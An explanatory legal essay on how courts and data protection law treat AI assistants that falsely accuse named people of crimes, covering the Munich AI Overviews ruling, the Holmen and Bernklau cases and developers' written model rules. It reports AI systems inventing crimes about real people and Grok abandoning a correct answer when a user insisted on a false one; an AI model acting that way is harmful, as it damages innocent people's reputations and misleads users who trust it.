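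Under Volokh's approach, the developer becomes liable for what its assistant publishes after the notice, once the developer has had a chance to act. If the bookkeeper complains on Monday about an answer his neighbour received on Saturday, he may stop the assistant from repeating it to the next person who asks, but he has no claim based on notice for Saturday's answer.

Developers could make notice more useful during emergencies. When someone complains that an assistant has named him as an attacker, the company only has to check whether officials or reliable outlets have named him, which should take minutes. If they have not, the assistant had no adequate basis for the accusation, and the company can block it without deciding whether the complainant is telling the truth. A guilty man could also get the accusation blocked, but he would gain very little, because the block would end when police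 announced his name.

For people accused in the first hours, though, a negligence claim is better than one that relies on notice. A developer's general knowledge that assistants sometimes accuse innocent people does not amount to actual malice towards any one of them, so Starbuck and Keene need to show that Google knew about specific falsehoods. That general knowledge can be enough for negligence, which depends on whether the developer should have foreseen the danger and taken reasonable care to prevent it. The bookkeeper could make that argument even about the first answer, which came before anyone had complained.

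## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

In Germany, someone who only wants a false statement stopped doesn't have to prove fault, as the American plaintiffs must. A court can order whoever caused the statement not to repeat it, however careful they were. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I issued such an order against Google over two AI Overviews that falsely tied two publishing companies to scams. In its judgment, LG München I (2026), the court treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement. The order is interim and awards no damages. The court granted it in a fast procedure without a full trial, on evidence that made the publishers' account likely.

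On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and falsely accused the business of dishonest practices, such as tricking customers into subscriptions. Another search six days later produced a similar answer. The first source cited in both Overviews was a law firm's warning about other companies, which didn't mention the publishers. The system had apparently merged separate businesses, much as a Bing summary had merged the educator Jeffery Battle with a criminal who had a similar name.

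The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred him to an online form, which he then used to complain again. A search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time the court ruled, the Overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious business.

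### Why the court treated the summary as Google's statement

German courts distinguish between someone who causes a violation directly and someone who contributes to another person's violation. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that they have long treated ordinary search engines as contributors. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine must act on a linked page only after someone points out a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines, and that an operator has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists. It had been somewhat stricter about autocomplete in 2013, because Google's own program produces the suggestions. Google was responsible for them in principle, but it still had to act only once it knew that a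 suggestion might violate someone's rights.

Google argued that an AI Overview is a kind of search result. The Munich court rejected this for three reasons, one of which was that Google's system had written the text in its own words and arranged it in its own way. The system answered the question with "Yes", sorted the false accusations under a heading about typical features of the scam, and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages had this structure. The court attributed the result to Google because Google chose to offer the system and only Google can influence its algorithms.

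The court gave more weight to claims that were in none of the sources. The first Overview falsely stated that the publishers were connected with the other companies and kept switching names, but no linked page supported either claim. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study in which AI Overviews regularly contained claims that their cited sources did not support.

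The court's remaining reason was that the publishers had nobody else to sue, since the law firm had never written about them. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would have to stop a false claim that took investigation to disprove. The bookkeeper in the street market example could face the same problem. If an assistant invented a claim that he had attacked someone, he would have nobody else to sue, and an employee reading his complaint could not tell at first glance whether the claim was true.

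The court also saw no reason to extend search engines' special protection to AI Overviews, because a list of links already makes the internet usable. Google could not rely on the European Union's Digital Services Act either, which limits the liability of companies that only host other people's content. American courts have not yet settled the comparable question under Section 230.

### Who should compare the summary with its sources

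Google told the court that readers can open the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. The judges replied that under German press law, a publisher is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An AI Overview also makes sense by itself, and the judges found no warning of errors in the two at issue. They added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. American courts have so far given different weight to such warnings.

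The judges thought Google could do the checking, because it could compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors, and could use automatic controls. An automatic check would take each claim in a draft, look for a passage that supports it, and confirm that the passage concerns the same person or company. In this case the last step would have been enough. The check would also have caught the false claim in another AI Overview that the author James Keene had received a life sentence, which the linked Wikipedia page did not mention.

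LG München I did not decide whether Google must make this comparison before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained twice. The judges suggested that a duty might arise only after a complaint, but they rejected Google's argument that it had to act only on obvious violations. For someone accused in the first hours after an attack, a check made after a complaint would come too late.

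In September 2026, a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to false statements about an individual. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor whose colleague searched for his name and the German word for being relieved of one's duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than an AI Overview, falsely attributed to him a conviction and several employment disputes that concerned another former professor. The doctor complained to Google the same day, 28 August, but Google declined to act, even after a letter from his lawyer. On 24 September the court prohibited the statements as interim relief, as the Munich court had done.

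The Aachen judges remarked that Google would have found that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That puts too much trust in the AI, which may agree with a complaint whether or not it is justified. After the Bondi Beach attack, for example, Grok dropped a correct answer because a user insisted on a false one. Comparing Google's answer with pages about the other professor would be a better test, because the result does not depend on who is complaining.

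### What the publishers won

The Munich court prohibited eight statements about one publisher and seven about the other. For each violation, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or detain members of Google's management for up to six months. Total detention may not exceed two years. Any fine would go to the state, so the publishers would have to bring a separate claim to recover lost business. Google must also pay 80 percent of the court costs.

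The order covers the statements as worded in the two Overviews, but German courts generally extend such orders to rewordings with essentially the same content. Google therefore can't comply by blocking particular sentences. Google argued that an update had already removed the text, so there was nothing left to prohibit. The judges disagreed, because the algorithms might produce the statements again and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. Their caution seems justified, since Grok repeated the story of the invented Bondi rescuer after calling it fake.

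The rules on proof also helped the publishers. In Germany, someone who spreads a factual claim that seriously damages a reputation must normally show that it is true, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to show that it is false. Google submitted complaints from review sites about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor customer service. The judges held that reviews by unknown users did not prove the accusations, and noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them.

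The judges classified the broadest accusation, that the business was known for dubious practices, as an opinion. German law protects opinions generously, even unreasonable ones, but the judges gave this one less protection because it rested on the false connection with other companies, and less still because it came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's conviction. An assistant's claim that someone is "suspicious" would be weakly protected for the same reasons if it were based on an invented fact.

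Two of the publishers' claims failed. The first was about the statement that they worked with a debt collection agency. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The second was about an accusation that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and collected debts. The judges found that neither Overview contained this accusation and that readers could at most have inferred it. This finding is puzzling because the last line of the first Overview uses nearly the same words. Grammatically, that line describes a scheme rather than the publishers. The judges may have read it that way, but they did not explain.

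### How far other courts agree

Google announced that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). As of early December 2026, no appeal decision seems to have been published. Under German procedure, an interim case can go no further than the regional appeal court, so the Federal Court of Justice could review the Munich reasoning only in an ordinary lawsuit. That court may address a related question sooner. In May 2026 the appeal court in Hamm ruled on false statements by a chatbot on a medical practice's website and allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

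A Frankfurt court ruled on a case about AI Overviews on 10 September 2025, before the Munich ruling. A group of doctors argued that an overview inaccurately described an operation they performed. They relied on competition law, which restricts how a dominant company may treat other businesses. The judges accepted that a false AI Overview could unfairly hinder a business, but rejected the doctors' application. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the judges considered the error too minor when read in context, while the marketing news site PPC Land reports that they found the summary was not false. On either account, the doctors lost because of what this particular summary said. The judges did not decide whether Google was its author.

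Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different view in a trademark case in which a perfume company objected to AI summaries comparing its products with cheaper imitations. Beckmann's *LG Berlin II* (2026) quotes the judges' reasoning that Google does not steer the content and merely provides the technical means to present what others have written. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent law firm Grünecker, reports that the judges also expected users to understand the text as a summary of other websites. The firm considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works, because the system generates each summary in response to a user's query and bases it on outside sources.

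The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin case was about whether Google had used a trademark in its own advertising, and websites had in fact made the comparisons. The Munich case was about accusations against the publishers that no website had made. But the Berlin judges thought that Google did not control the content, while the Munich judges thought that only Google could, and a higher court will probably have to settle that disagreement.

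### When the source itself is false

Comparing a summary with its sources only catches what the system has added. After the Bondi Beach attack, Grok could have checked every detail about "Edward Crabtree" against the fake article and found that they all matched. The comparison would also find no error if three posts accused the bookkeeper and the assistant accurately reported that three people had accused him.

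Two of the Munich court's reasons are also weaker in such a case, because the accusation appears in a source and the injured person can in theory sue whoever wrote it. In practice, that person may not be able to find the writer, since a service can hide a website's owner, as one did with the Crabtree site. Still, the judges held Google responsible for claims it might have taken from customer reviews, because it had put them in its own words. That suggests a faithful summary of a false report can still violate German law. But the court did not explain how Google should recognise that a report is false. A company can't learn that by rereading the page, so it needs some way to judge whether the evidence is good enough to justify repeating the claim.

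### The German rules on reporting a suspicion

German courts have developed such a test for journalists. They allow reports that someone may have done wrong, known as *Verdachtsberichterstattung* or suspicion reporting, under four conditions. The report must have a minimum of evidence behind it, it must not prejudge the person's guilt, the person must normally have had a chance to respond, and the matter must be serious enough to justify public interest. Courts apply a stricter test to reports that identify the suspect. The rulings on Google did not involve these conditions, but an assistant's possible answers about the street market attack can be tested against them.

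More serious accusations require more evidence. According to the Federal Court of Justice, a criminal investigation alone is not enough, because prosecutors must open one on fairly slight grounds. This differs from the American case about Richard Jewell, which the newspaper won largely because it had reported the FBI's suspicion accurately. A German court would also have considered what evidence supported that suspicion. The posts about the bookkeeper and the white van in the video fall far short of the evidence required. An official announcement is much better evidence, and journalists may usually rely on it, but they must still decide for themselves whether to publish a name.

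To avoid prejudging guilt, a report must leave the outcome open and include facts in the suspect's favour. If police had arrested the bookkeeper, an assistant would have to mention that he had not been tried. If reporters had also published his employer's confirmation that he was at his desk, the assistant would have to include that too. Adding "allegedly" to a list of incriminating details would not be enough.

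An assistant relies on reporters to have given the bookkeeper a chance to respond, and it must include his reply. A system that shortens a lawful 900-word article to three sentences may cut the denial and keep the suspicion. The summary could then be unlawful even though every word of it is in the source.

An attack that kills two people easily meets the public interest condition. A rumour that the bookkeeper once stole from a shop would not, even if someone had posted it that morning and a user asked about it, because his connection with the attack would not make the rest of his life newsworthy.

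A report may generally identify a suspect only if the crime is serious or particularly concerns the public. Courts also weigh the strength of the evidence, the suspect's position in public life and how far the case has progressed. In February 2026 a court in Augsburg upheld an injunction against an identifying report, and LG Augsburg's *Verdachtsberichterstattung* (2026) lists the "pillory effect" and the right to respond among the subjects of the case. The market attack is serious enough, but the bookkeeper is a private person and the evidence against him is negligible, so an answer about who did it should not name him.

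If the neighbour has typed his name, an assistant can't leave him unidentified, because she will read its answer as being about him. Any suspicion it reported would have to meet the stricter test. It can avoid reporting one by answering that police have not named anyone and that no reliable evidence connects him with the attack.

### Whether these duties would end useful summaries

Grünecker warns that treating every AI summary as the company's own statement could lead it to restrict summaries far too much. Google went further at the Munich hearing, saying that such liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges noted that it had offered no evidence. There is some reason to take the concern about excessive restriction seriously, since Google already limits AI summaries on sensitive subjects such as medicine and finance, in some cases to less than one percent of searches, according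 to heise. It could do the same with people's names. Search users would still have the links, but chatbot users might get no answer at all, even about a widely reported conviction.

The suspicion rules could also be too strict for emergencies if an assistant applied them to every sentence. Police may publish a fugitive's name and photograph because he is armed, and people nearby need that information before anyone has obtained his side of the story. Journalists can generally pass on such an appeal, and an assistant should be able to as well, with its source and time.

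A system that checks its claims can remove an unsupported accusation and keep the rest of the answer. In its later Overview about the publishers, Google still answered the search and told readers that the publishers and the dubious business were different companies. That was more useful to a worried customer than either the false accusation or no Overview, although it appeared only after the publishers had hired a lawyer.

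## Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint and European privacy law

Unlike the Munich publishers, which are companies, individuals in Europe also have rights under data protection law, which can apply even if nobody else has seen the false statement. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his three sons. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. As far as anyone knows, only he received this answer, so he would probably have no claim under American defamation law.

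The Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on Arve Hjalmar Holmen's behalf on 20 March 2025. It accused OpenAI of breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal information, which Norway also applies although it is not in the EU. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data and suggested a fine.

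### Why the true details made the answer worse

ChatGPT's false story correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children. He told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the story also got the age gap between his sons roughly right. Because of these details, a reader could not assume the story was about another man with the same name.

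The true details also make the false accusation easier to believe, especially for people who know Holmen slightly. A new colleague who had heard where he came from and that he had three sons would find both facts in the answer, and might trust the rest. A close friend would know that all three boys were alive, while a stranger could not check any of the details from memory. Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it, since some people think there is "no smoke without fire".

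It is unclear how ChatGPT got the details right. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, which produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It accepted that those searches might have influenced the answer about his children. If Holmen supplied some of the details himself, the answer is weaker evidence that OpenAI's model held data about his family, but a colleague who saw it would find it just as convincing.

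OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply when he complained, according to noyb. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that the assistant could now search the web, which made it more accurate. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the accusation. But the original conversation was still available at its link when noyb complained.

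noyb argued that Norway should decide the case itself, because OpenAI's American company controls the model and its small Dublin office does not. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over as lead authority anyway. noyb's page on the case lists no step after 30 June 2025 and, 20 months after the complaint, still gives its status as pending.

### Martin Bernklau and role confusion

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, Germany, typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. Copilot falsely described him as having committed several serious crimes. The crimes were real, unlike the murders in Holmen's case, but other people had stood trial for them, and Bernklau had covered the trials as a court reporter. Copilot also gave out his address, telephone number and directions to his home, according to a German television report that the video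 company alugha published in translation.

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, gives a likely explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau's name had appeared for years beside words about abuse, violence and fraud, so those words became the most likely continuation when someone asked about him. Thorne is inferring this from how such models generally work, since Microsoft does not publish Copilot's training data.

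Copilot also drew on search results, and the form of a German court report makes the mistake easier. German newspapers usually leave out a defendant's full name. A typical article gives the reporter's name at the top, then begins with something like "A 54-year-old man confessed on Monday". The reporter's may be the only full name on the page, while most of the text describes the defendant's age, background and conduct. A model writing about the named person can easily attach the defendant's description to the reporter's name. The television report quotes one false answer that gave Bernklau's age as 54 and another that gave it as 37, which suggests that Copilot took each description from a different defendant. If so, the custom of withholding names to protect defendants contributed to the false accusations against him.

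Lawyers, judges and expert witnesses run the same risk, as do people with even slighter connections to a case. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes how Google's AI falsely identified a newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer in a decades-old case. The newspaper had named the illustrator in a picture credit. Google quickly corrected the mistake.

An assistant can confuse people's roles and still pass a simple check against its sources. Bernklau's name was on the page, it referred to the right man, and the crime was real. The check must also establish his role in the article. A byline shows only who wrote the article, so an assistant should not connect anyone with a crime unless a sentence in the source does. This matters particularly in unfolding news, when police often withhold a suspect's name while reporters are already naming witnesses, victims and officials.

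Bernklau first went to the police. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. A data protection official then contacted Microsoft, and the false answers disappeared but returned after three days. When the television reporters asked Microsoft about the case, it referred them to its terms of use, which disclaim liability. Bernklau hired a lawyer.

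Publicity seems to have helped him more. After the German broadcaster SWR reported his case, Copilot began citing that report and telling users that an AI system had falsely accused him. Nieman Lab reported that by 22 September 2024 Microsoft had set up an automatic response that cleared him. This was much better, but the answer that The Decoder saw still listed the false accusations, so someone who wanted to know about his writing on culture would have learned of them. An assistant should bring up a false accusation only if the user asks about it.

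### What the GDPR requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb argues that OpenAI in effect admits it cannot comply, because its terms warn that answers may be wrong. That goes too far, since a company can take every reasonable step and still make a mistake. noyb argues more convincingly that a disclaimer telling users to check important information does not correct anything. Holmen's new colleague would also have had nowhere obvious to check.

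Under Article 16, people can demand that a company correct inaccurate data about them. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in some circumstances, for example when the company had no lawful basis for using the data. The law firm Carter-Ruck explains that the right to erasure does not cover data a company needs to exercise freedom of expression and information.

The GDPR is stricter about data on crime. Under Article 10, only official authorities may process data about criminal convictions and offences, unless EU or national law authorises others to do so and provides safeguards. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that this covers reports of investigations and trials even when the defendant was not convicted. Read literally, Article 10 could stop a search engine from listing any article about a named defendant. The court avoided that result by holding that a search engine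 has to consider the restriction only when the defendant asks it to remove a link. It is not settled whether assistants will get the same allowance. It is also unclear whether an invented conviction counts as data about a conviction, though it would be strange if Article 10 protected convicted people more than it protected Holmen.

### Whether an assistant can claim the exemption for journalism

A newspaper could hardly cover a trial if every defendant could invoke these rules. Article 85 therefore requires each country to exempt journalism from many of them, as far as is necessary to protect free expression. The exemptions vary by country.

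Some rulings would help an AI developer claim the exemption for journalism. In *Satamedia* (2008), the Court of Justice held that journalism includes any activity whose sole aim is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, and that people outside the media can claim the exemption. In *Buivids* (2019), it accepted that a man who had filmed police officers and put the video on YouTube might qualify. The developer of a bot that posts summaries of the news, as Grok did on X in 2024, therefore has at least an arguable case.

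But in *Google Spain* (2014), the same court thought a search engine did not appear to qualify, even when the articles it listed did. An assistant that answers a question about a named person does much the same job as a search engine, and a private reply to one user hardly discloses anything to the public. Journalists also pick a subject because the public has some reason to know about it, whereas an assistant will answer questions about anybody, including questions like Holmen's that have nothing to do with news.

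The British version of the exemption requires the publisher to reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest. A developer can hardly show that it believed this about an answer no employee has read. It could reply that it has adopted general rules about which answers are in the public interest. That might persuade a court if the rules were specific and the assistant followed them.

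A newspaper that runs an assistant on its own archive probably has the strongest claim to the exemption. A general assistant probably can't rely on it for most of its answers about people. Courts will still have to protect some of those answers, because users need to be able to ask whether a minister has a conviction for fraud. Courts could do that by weighing the competing rights in each case, as they do for search engines. Neither the exemption nor this weighing of rights should protect an invented accusation, because informing the public does not require one.

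### When the law restricts a true report

In English law, truth is a defence to defamation but not to misuse of private information. In *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent)* (2022), the UK Supreme Court ruled for a businessman, whose name the courts have kept secret, against a news organisation whose report was factually correct.

ZXC was a regional chief executive at a large public company. In 2016 Bloomberg reported that a British agency was investigating him. Bloomberg relied almost entirely on a confidential letter in which the agency had asked a foreign government for help. The agency had interviewed ZXC but not charged him. A judge awarded him £25,000 and barred Bloomberg from republishing the information in England and Wales, according to Crimeline's *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent) [2022] UKSC 5*.

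English courts decide privacy claims against publishers in two stages. They ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy and, if so, whether the publisher's freedom of expression outweighs it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that someone under criminal investigation generally has that expectation before being charged, though the facts of a case can displace this starting point. *He who must not be named…until charged*, by the law firm Weightmans, explains that the expectation ends when the person is charged.

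Bloomberg argued that the public understands the presumption of innocence, so news of an investigation does less damage than the courts assume. The judges replied that the presumption is a rule for criminal trials, and that this case depended on how people actually react to such news. Richard Jewell's experience supports their view, since attributing the suspicion to investigators did little to protect him.

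Bloomberg also pointed out that defamation law assumes a sensible reader who can tell suspicion from guilt. The court answered that misuse of private information is a separate claim, meant to protect private life whether the information is true or false. That distinction is clear in law, but it means that English courts assume a more sensible public in defamation cases than in privacy cases.

The judges also rejected Bloomberg's argument that business conduct is not part of private life. They said serious damage to a person's reputation can affect their relationships, wherever the conduct took place. They accepted that a senior businessman must put up with more criticism than a private person, but said he does not have to put up with unlimited exposure.

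The most serious objection is that the ruling makes investigators harder to scrutinise, a concern that also arose over Jewell. An agency could, for example, quietly drop a case against a powerful person. LexisNexis' *Bloomberg v ZXC (UKSC)* (2022) also notes that the ruling puts pressure on the long-standing rule in *Bonnard v Perryman*, under which courts seldom stop a publication before trial if the publisher intends to prove that it is true. A claimant who couldn't get an injunction in defamation might seek one in privacy instead.

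Defenders of the ruling can point to the second stage in reply. Bloomberg's article did little more than repeat the confidential letter, and the trial judge gave weight to that. Reporters with their own evidence of corruption, or of misconduct by the agency, would have a better case. But editors must predict how a judge will strike the balance, and a cautious editor may drop a story that the court would have allowed.

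An assistant loses less by waiting, because it rarely has evidence of its own. Suppose police have questioned the bookkeeper from the street market example and a local website has found out. If his neighbour asks whether he did it, the assistant can truthfully answer that police have not charged or publicly named anyone, without mentioning the interview.

### Delisting an inaccurate search result

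EU law has a more developed procedure for false statements in search results, called delisting. The search engine stops showing a link when someone searches for a particular name, but the page stays online and other searches can still find it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) summarises the leading case, C-460/20. Two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles criticising the group's business model, which they said were inaccurate. Google refused because it did not know whether the articles were true. The court held that the person requesting removal must prove that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and don't have to sue the website first. If that evidence is enough, Google must remove the link.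 If the inaccuracy is not obvious, Google can refuse, and the person can then go to a regulator or a court.

Google does not have to investigate for itself. That is reasonable for a list of links to other people's articles, but less so for an answer an assistant has written, as the Munich judges recognised. The procedure also does not help someone like Holmen, because no page accused him, so there was no link to remove.

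Other parts of the court's case law would also work well for assistants. Under C-460/20, a search engine that knows of legal proceedings over an article's accuracy must warn users about them. *GC and Others* requires a search engine to arrange results so that they reflect the current legal position, with the most recent information about a case first, and to do this no later than when someone asks for delisting. An assistant could do the same without waiting for a request. If police have released a man, the answer should begin with his release rather than his arrest.

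The managers had also asked Google to remove thumbnail photographs of them from its image results. The court required a separate assessment of the photographs, because a photograph shown without its article gives the public less information but still exposes the person. Michael Mallinson's case shows the danger, since the false accusation against him depended on a photograph of him beside one of another man.

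Critics can fairly object that the claimants in C-460/20 were businessmen who wanted critical articles to be harder to find. The court also held that freedom of expression cannot count in favour of keeping a result once a significant part of it proves inaccurate. A long and mostly accurate investigation could therefore disappear from searches for a person's name because of one substantial error. In the ruling's defence, the person who complains must prove the inaccuracy, and the publisher can correct the error. An assistant can leave out the false claim and report the rest, whereas a search engine has to keep or drop the whole article.

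### Whether correction comes fast enough for news

A company normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR, and can take up to two months more for a complicated one. That is far too slow for a rumour like the one about Mallinson.

Complaints to regulators take much longer. In another case about OpenAI, someone dissatisfied with its response to a request for personal data complained to the Dutch regulator in October 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received the file in April 2024 and first wrote to OpenAI about it that September, according to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). Norway was slower still, taking 2,453 days on noyb's complaint about Xandr, an advertising company. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, found no recorded step in 1,702 of those days.

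| Case | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Bernklau | Copilot's false answers disappeared after an official contacted Microsoft | They returned after three days |
| The doctor in Aachen | A court prohibited false statements in Google's AI Mode | 27 days after he complained to Google |
| The complaint about access to data | The Irish regulator treated it as settled | About 18 months |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Still pending | More than 20 months |
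| ZXC | The High Court ruled in his favour | About three years after the article |
| Xandr | The Norwegian regulator imposed a fine | 2,453 days |

Regulators may get slower as more people contact them. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts to the Irish regulator rose by 45 percent in 2025 and were 60 percent above 2024 levels in early 2026. The regulator's Brussels attaché attributed much of the rise to people using language models to draft their complaints.

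Fines have not put much pressure on developers either. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, which had been the only final European penalty concerning ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same article notes that regulators have sometimes got quick results without fines. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and an opt-out from training within weeks. In August 2024, the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and by September X had agreed to stop.

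Both of those interventions concerned whole products and millions of users, and a regulator is unlikely to act that fast for one man. Like notice in the American suits, these rights are more useful against a false answer that keeps coming back, as the one about Bernklau did.

### Whether a developer can remove a fact from a model

A language model does not store each person's information in a separate record that can be deleted. Training adjusts billions of numbers, each of which can affect answers about many subjects. In the Irish access case, OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people either. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but not for every passage about someone. It found no copy of the complainant's address and offered to filter his verified details out of future training, which would not change a model it had already trained.

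The model seems to have made up a typical crime story and attached it to Holmen's name, so there was probably no false sentence to delete. Removing the true information about him would not prevent this, and might leave the model with even less to go on. noyb wants OpenAI to train the model further until it gives accurate results about him. But Holmen has no public profile, so an accurate assistant would say it has no reliable information about him.

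Bernklau's articles were true, but Thorne suggests that a permanent fix would require removing his name from them in the training data. That might break the false connection, but it would also deny him credit for decades of journalism. Developers can instead train a model on corrected answers or alter the parts that seem to produce the claim. Either method can change the usual answer, but the old claim may return when someone words the question differently.

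In response to an earlier noyb complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block the information in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it. noyb objects that the GDPR also applies to data a company keeps internally. Regulators have not agreed on whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store it. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, concluded that the answer depends on the model.

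Most people mainly need the false answer to stop, and a filter that catches it in any wording would help them nearly as much as removing it from the model. In unfolding news, the accusation usually comes from text the assistant retrieves rather than from the model. Removal becomes more important later, if a developer trains its next model on the false posts. It is most important for models that anyone can download, because a developer's filter does not protect people from copies running on other computers.

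## What developers' written rules say about named people

Courts and regulators usually act after an assistant has accused someone, but a developer can act earlier by writing down how its model should answer and training the model to match. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. xAI has published some of Grok's system prompts, the instructions a developer puts in front of every conversation.

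Developers also publish usage policies, which bind customers and not the model. OpenAI's policy forbids people to use its services for defamation or harassment, and Meta has a similar rule for its Llama models. These policies matter when a customer wants fifty posts accusing a former colleague of theft. But a woman who asks whether her neighbour attacked the street market breaks no rule, and if the assistant falsely says yes, the fault is in the model's answer, not her question. OpenAI (2025) made a similar distinction in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, explaining that it handles some breaches of its usage policies mainly outside the model because they depend on what people do with a text afterwards.

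### What OpenAI tells its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to people's intentions, minimise harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes a model being truthful about its uncertainty, and care includes attending to the people affected and following professional norms. A man whom strangers accuse of murder is certainly affected, even though he isn't part of the conversation. On a generous reading, professional norms would include a newsroom's caution about naming suspects.

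In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, though many passages had been moved or reworded. The 2025 version is therefore a good guide to OpenAI's approach, but not to its current wording.

In 2025, OpenAI told its models not to answer requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if the information was available online. This was a root-level rule, so neither users nor businesses building on the model could switch it off. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now emphasizes private information more when it explains what root-level rules are for. The rule would stop an assistant from giving out the bookkeeper's home address. It is a poor fit for the false claim that he was the attacker, because a privacy rule mainly keeps people from learning true things.

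An exception covered text that users supplied themselves. If the neighbour pasted in the three posts and asked for a summary, the model could write one because she already had them. That reasoning is weaker if she plans to send the summary to the whole street.

Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a privacy example from the new version. A user tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant, and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy. The secret in this example is the user's own, but the same reasoning could help the bookkeeper if his neighbour confides her suspicion to an assistant one day and asks it for help with a street newsletter the next.

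The 2025 version had no separate rule on unproven accusations. It came closest in a list of risks, where OpenAI gave "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a model's own mistakes. As with any other doubtful fact, the model was supposed to use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that no confident answer was possible.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how a general rule can go wrong for private people. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer mentions reports of interest, suggests possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks it as a violation to reply only that it's all speculation. That is sensible for a takeover, but a model that copied the pattern for the bookkeeper would write that reports suggest he was the attacker, offer a few possible motives and add that police have not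 confirmed it. Under the American republication rule, that last clause might not protect the developer, and it would help the bookkeeper very little.

### Whose losses count

OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it guesses. Suppose a right guess is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong guess is worth −L. Guessing is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right guess does good, the model needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If it does 99 times as much harm, the model needs to be more than 99 percent sure.

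A lot depends on whose losses go into L. OpenAI told the model to consider "the potential consequences to the user from relying on a wrong answer". The neighbour loses fairly little if she wrongly suspects the bookkeeper, while he may lose his clients or have to leave his home. OpenAI also said that a model should be more cautious wherever an error could have significant real-world consequences. Those can include the bookkeeper's losses, but the model has to infer that.

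OpenAI's ranking of answers works better if the model treats the question as one about evidence. The model can then reply, "Police have not named anyone, and nothing reliable connects him with the attack," which is a confident right answer, the kind OpenAI ranks highest.

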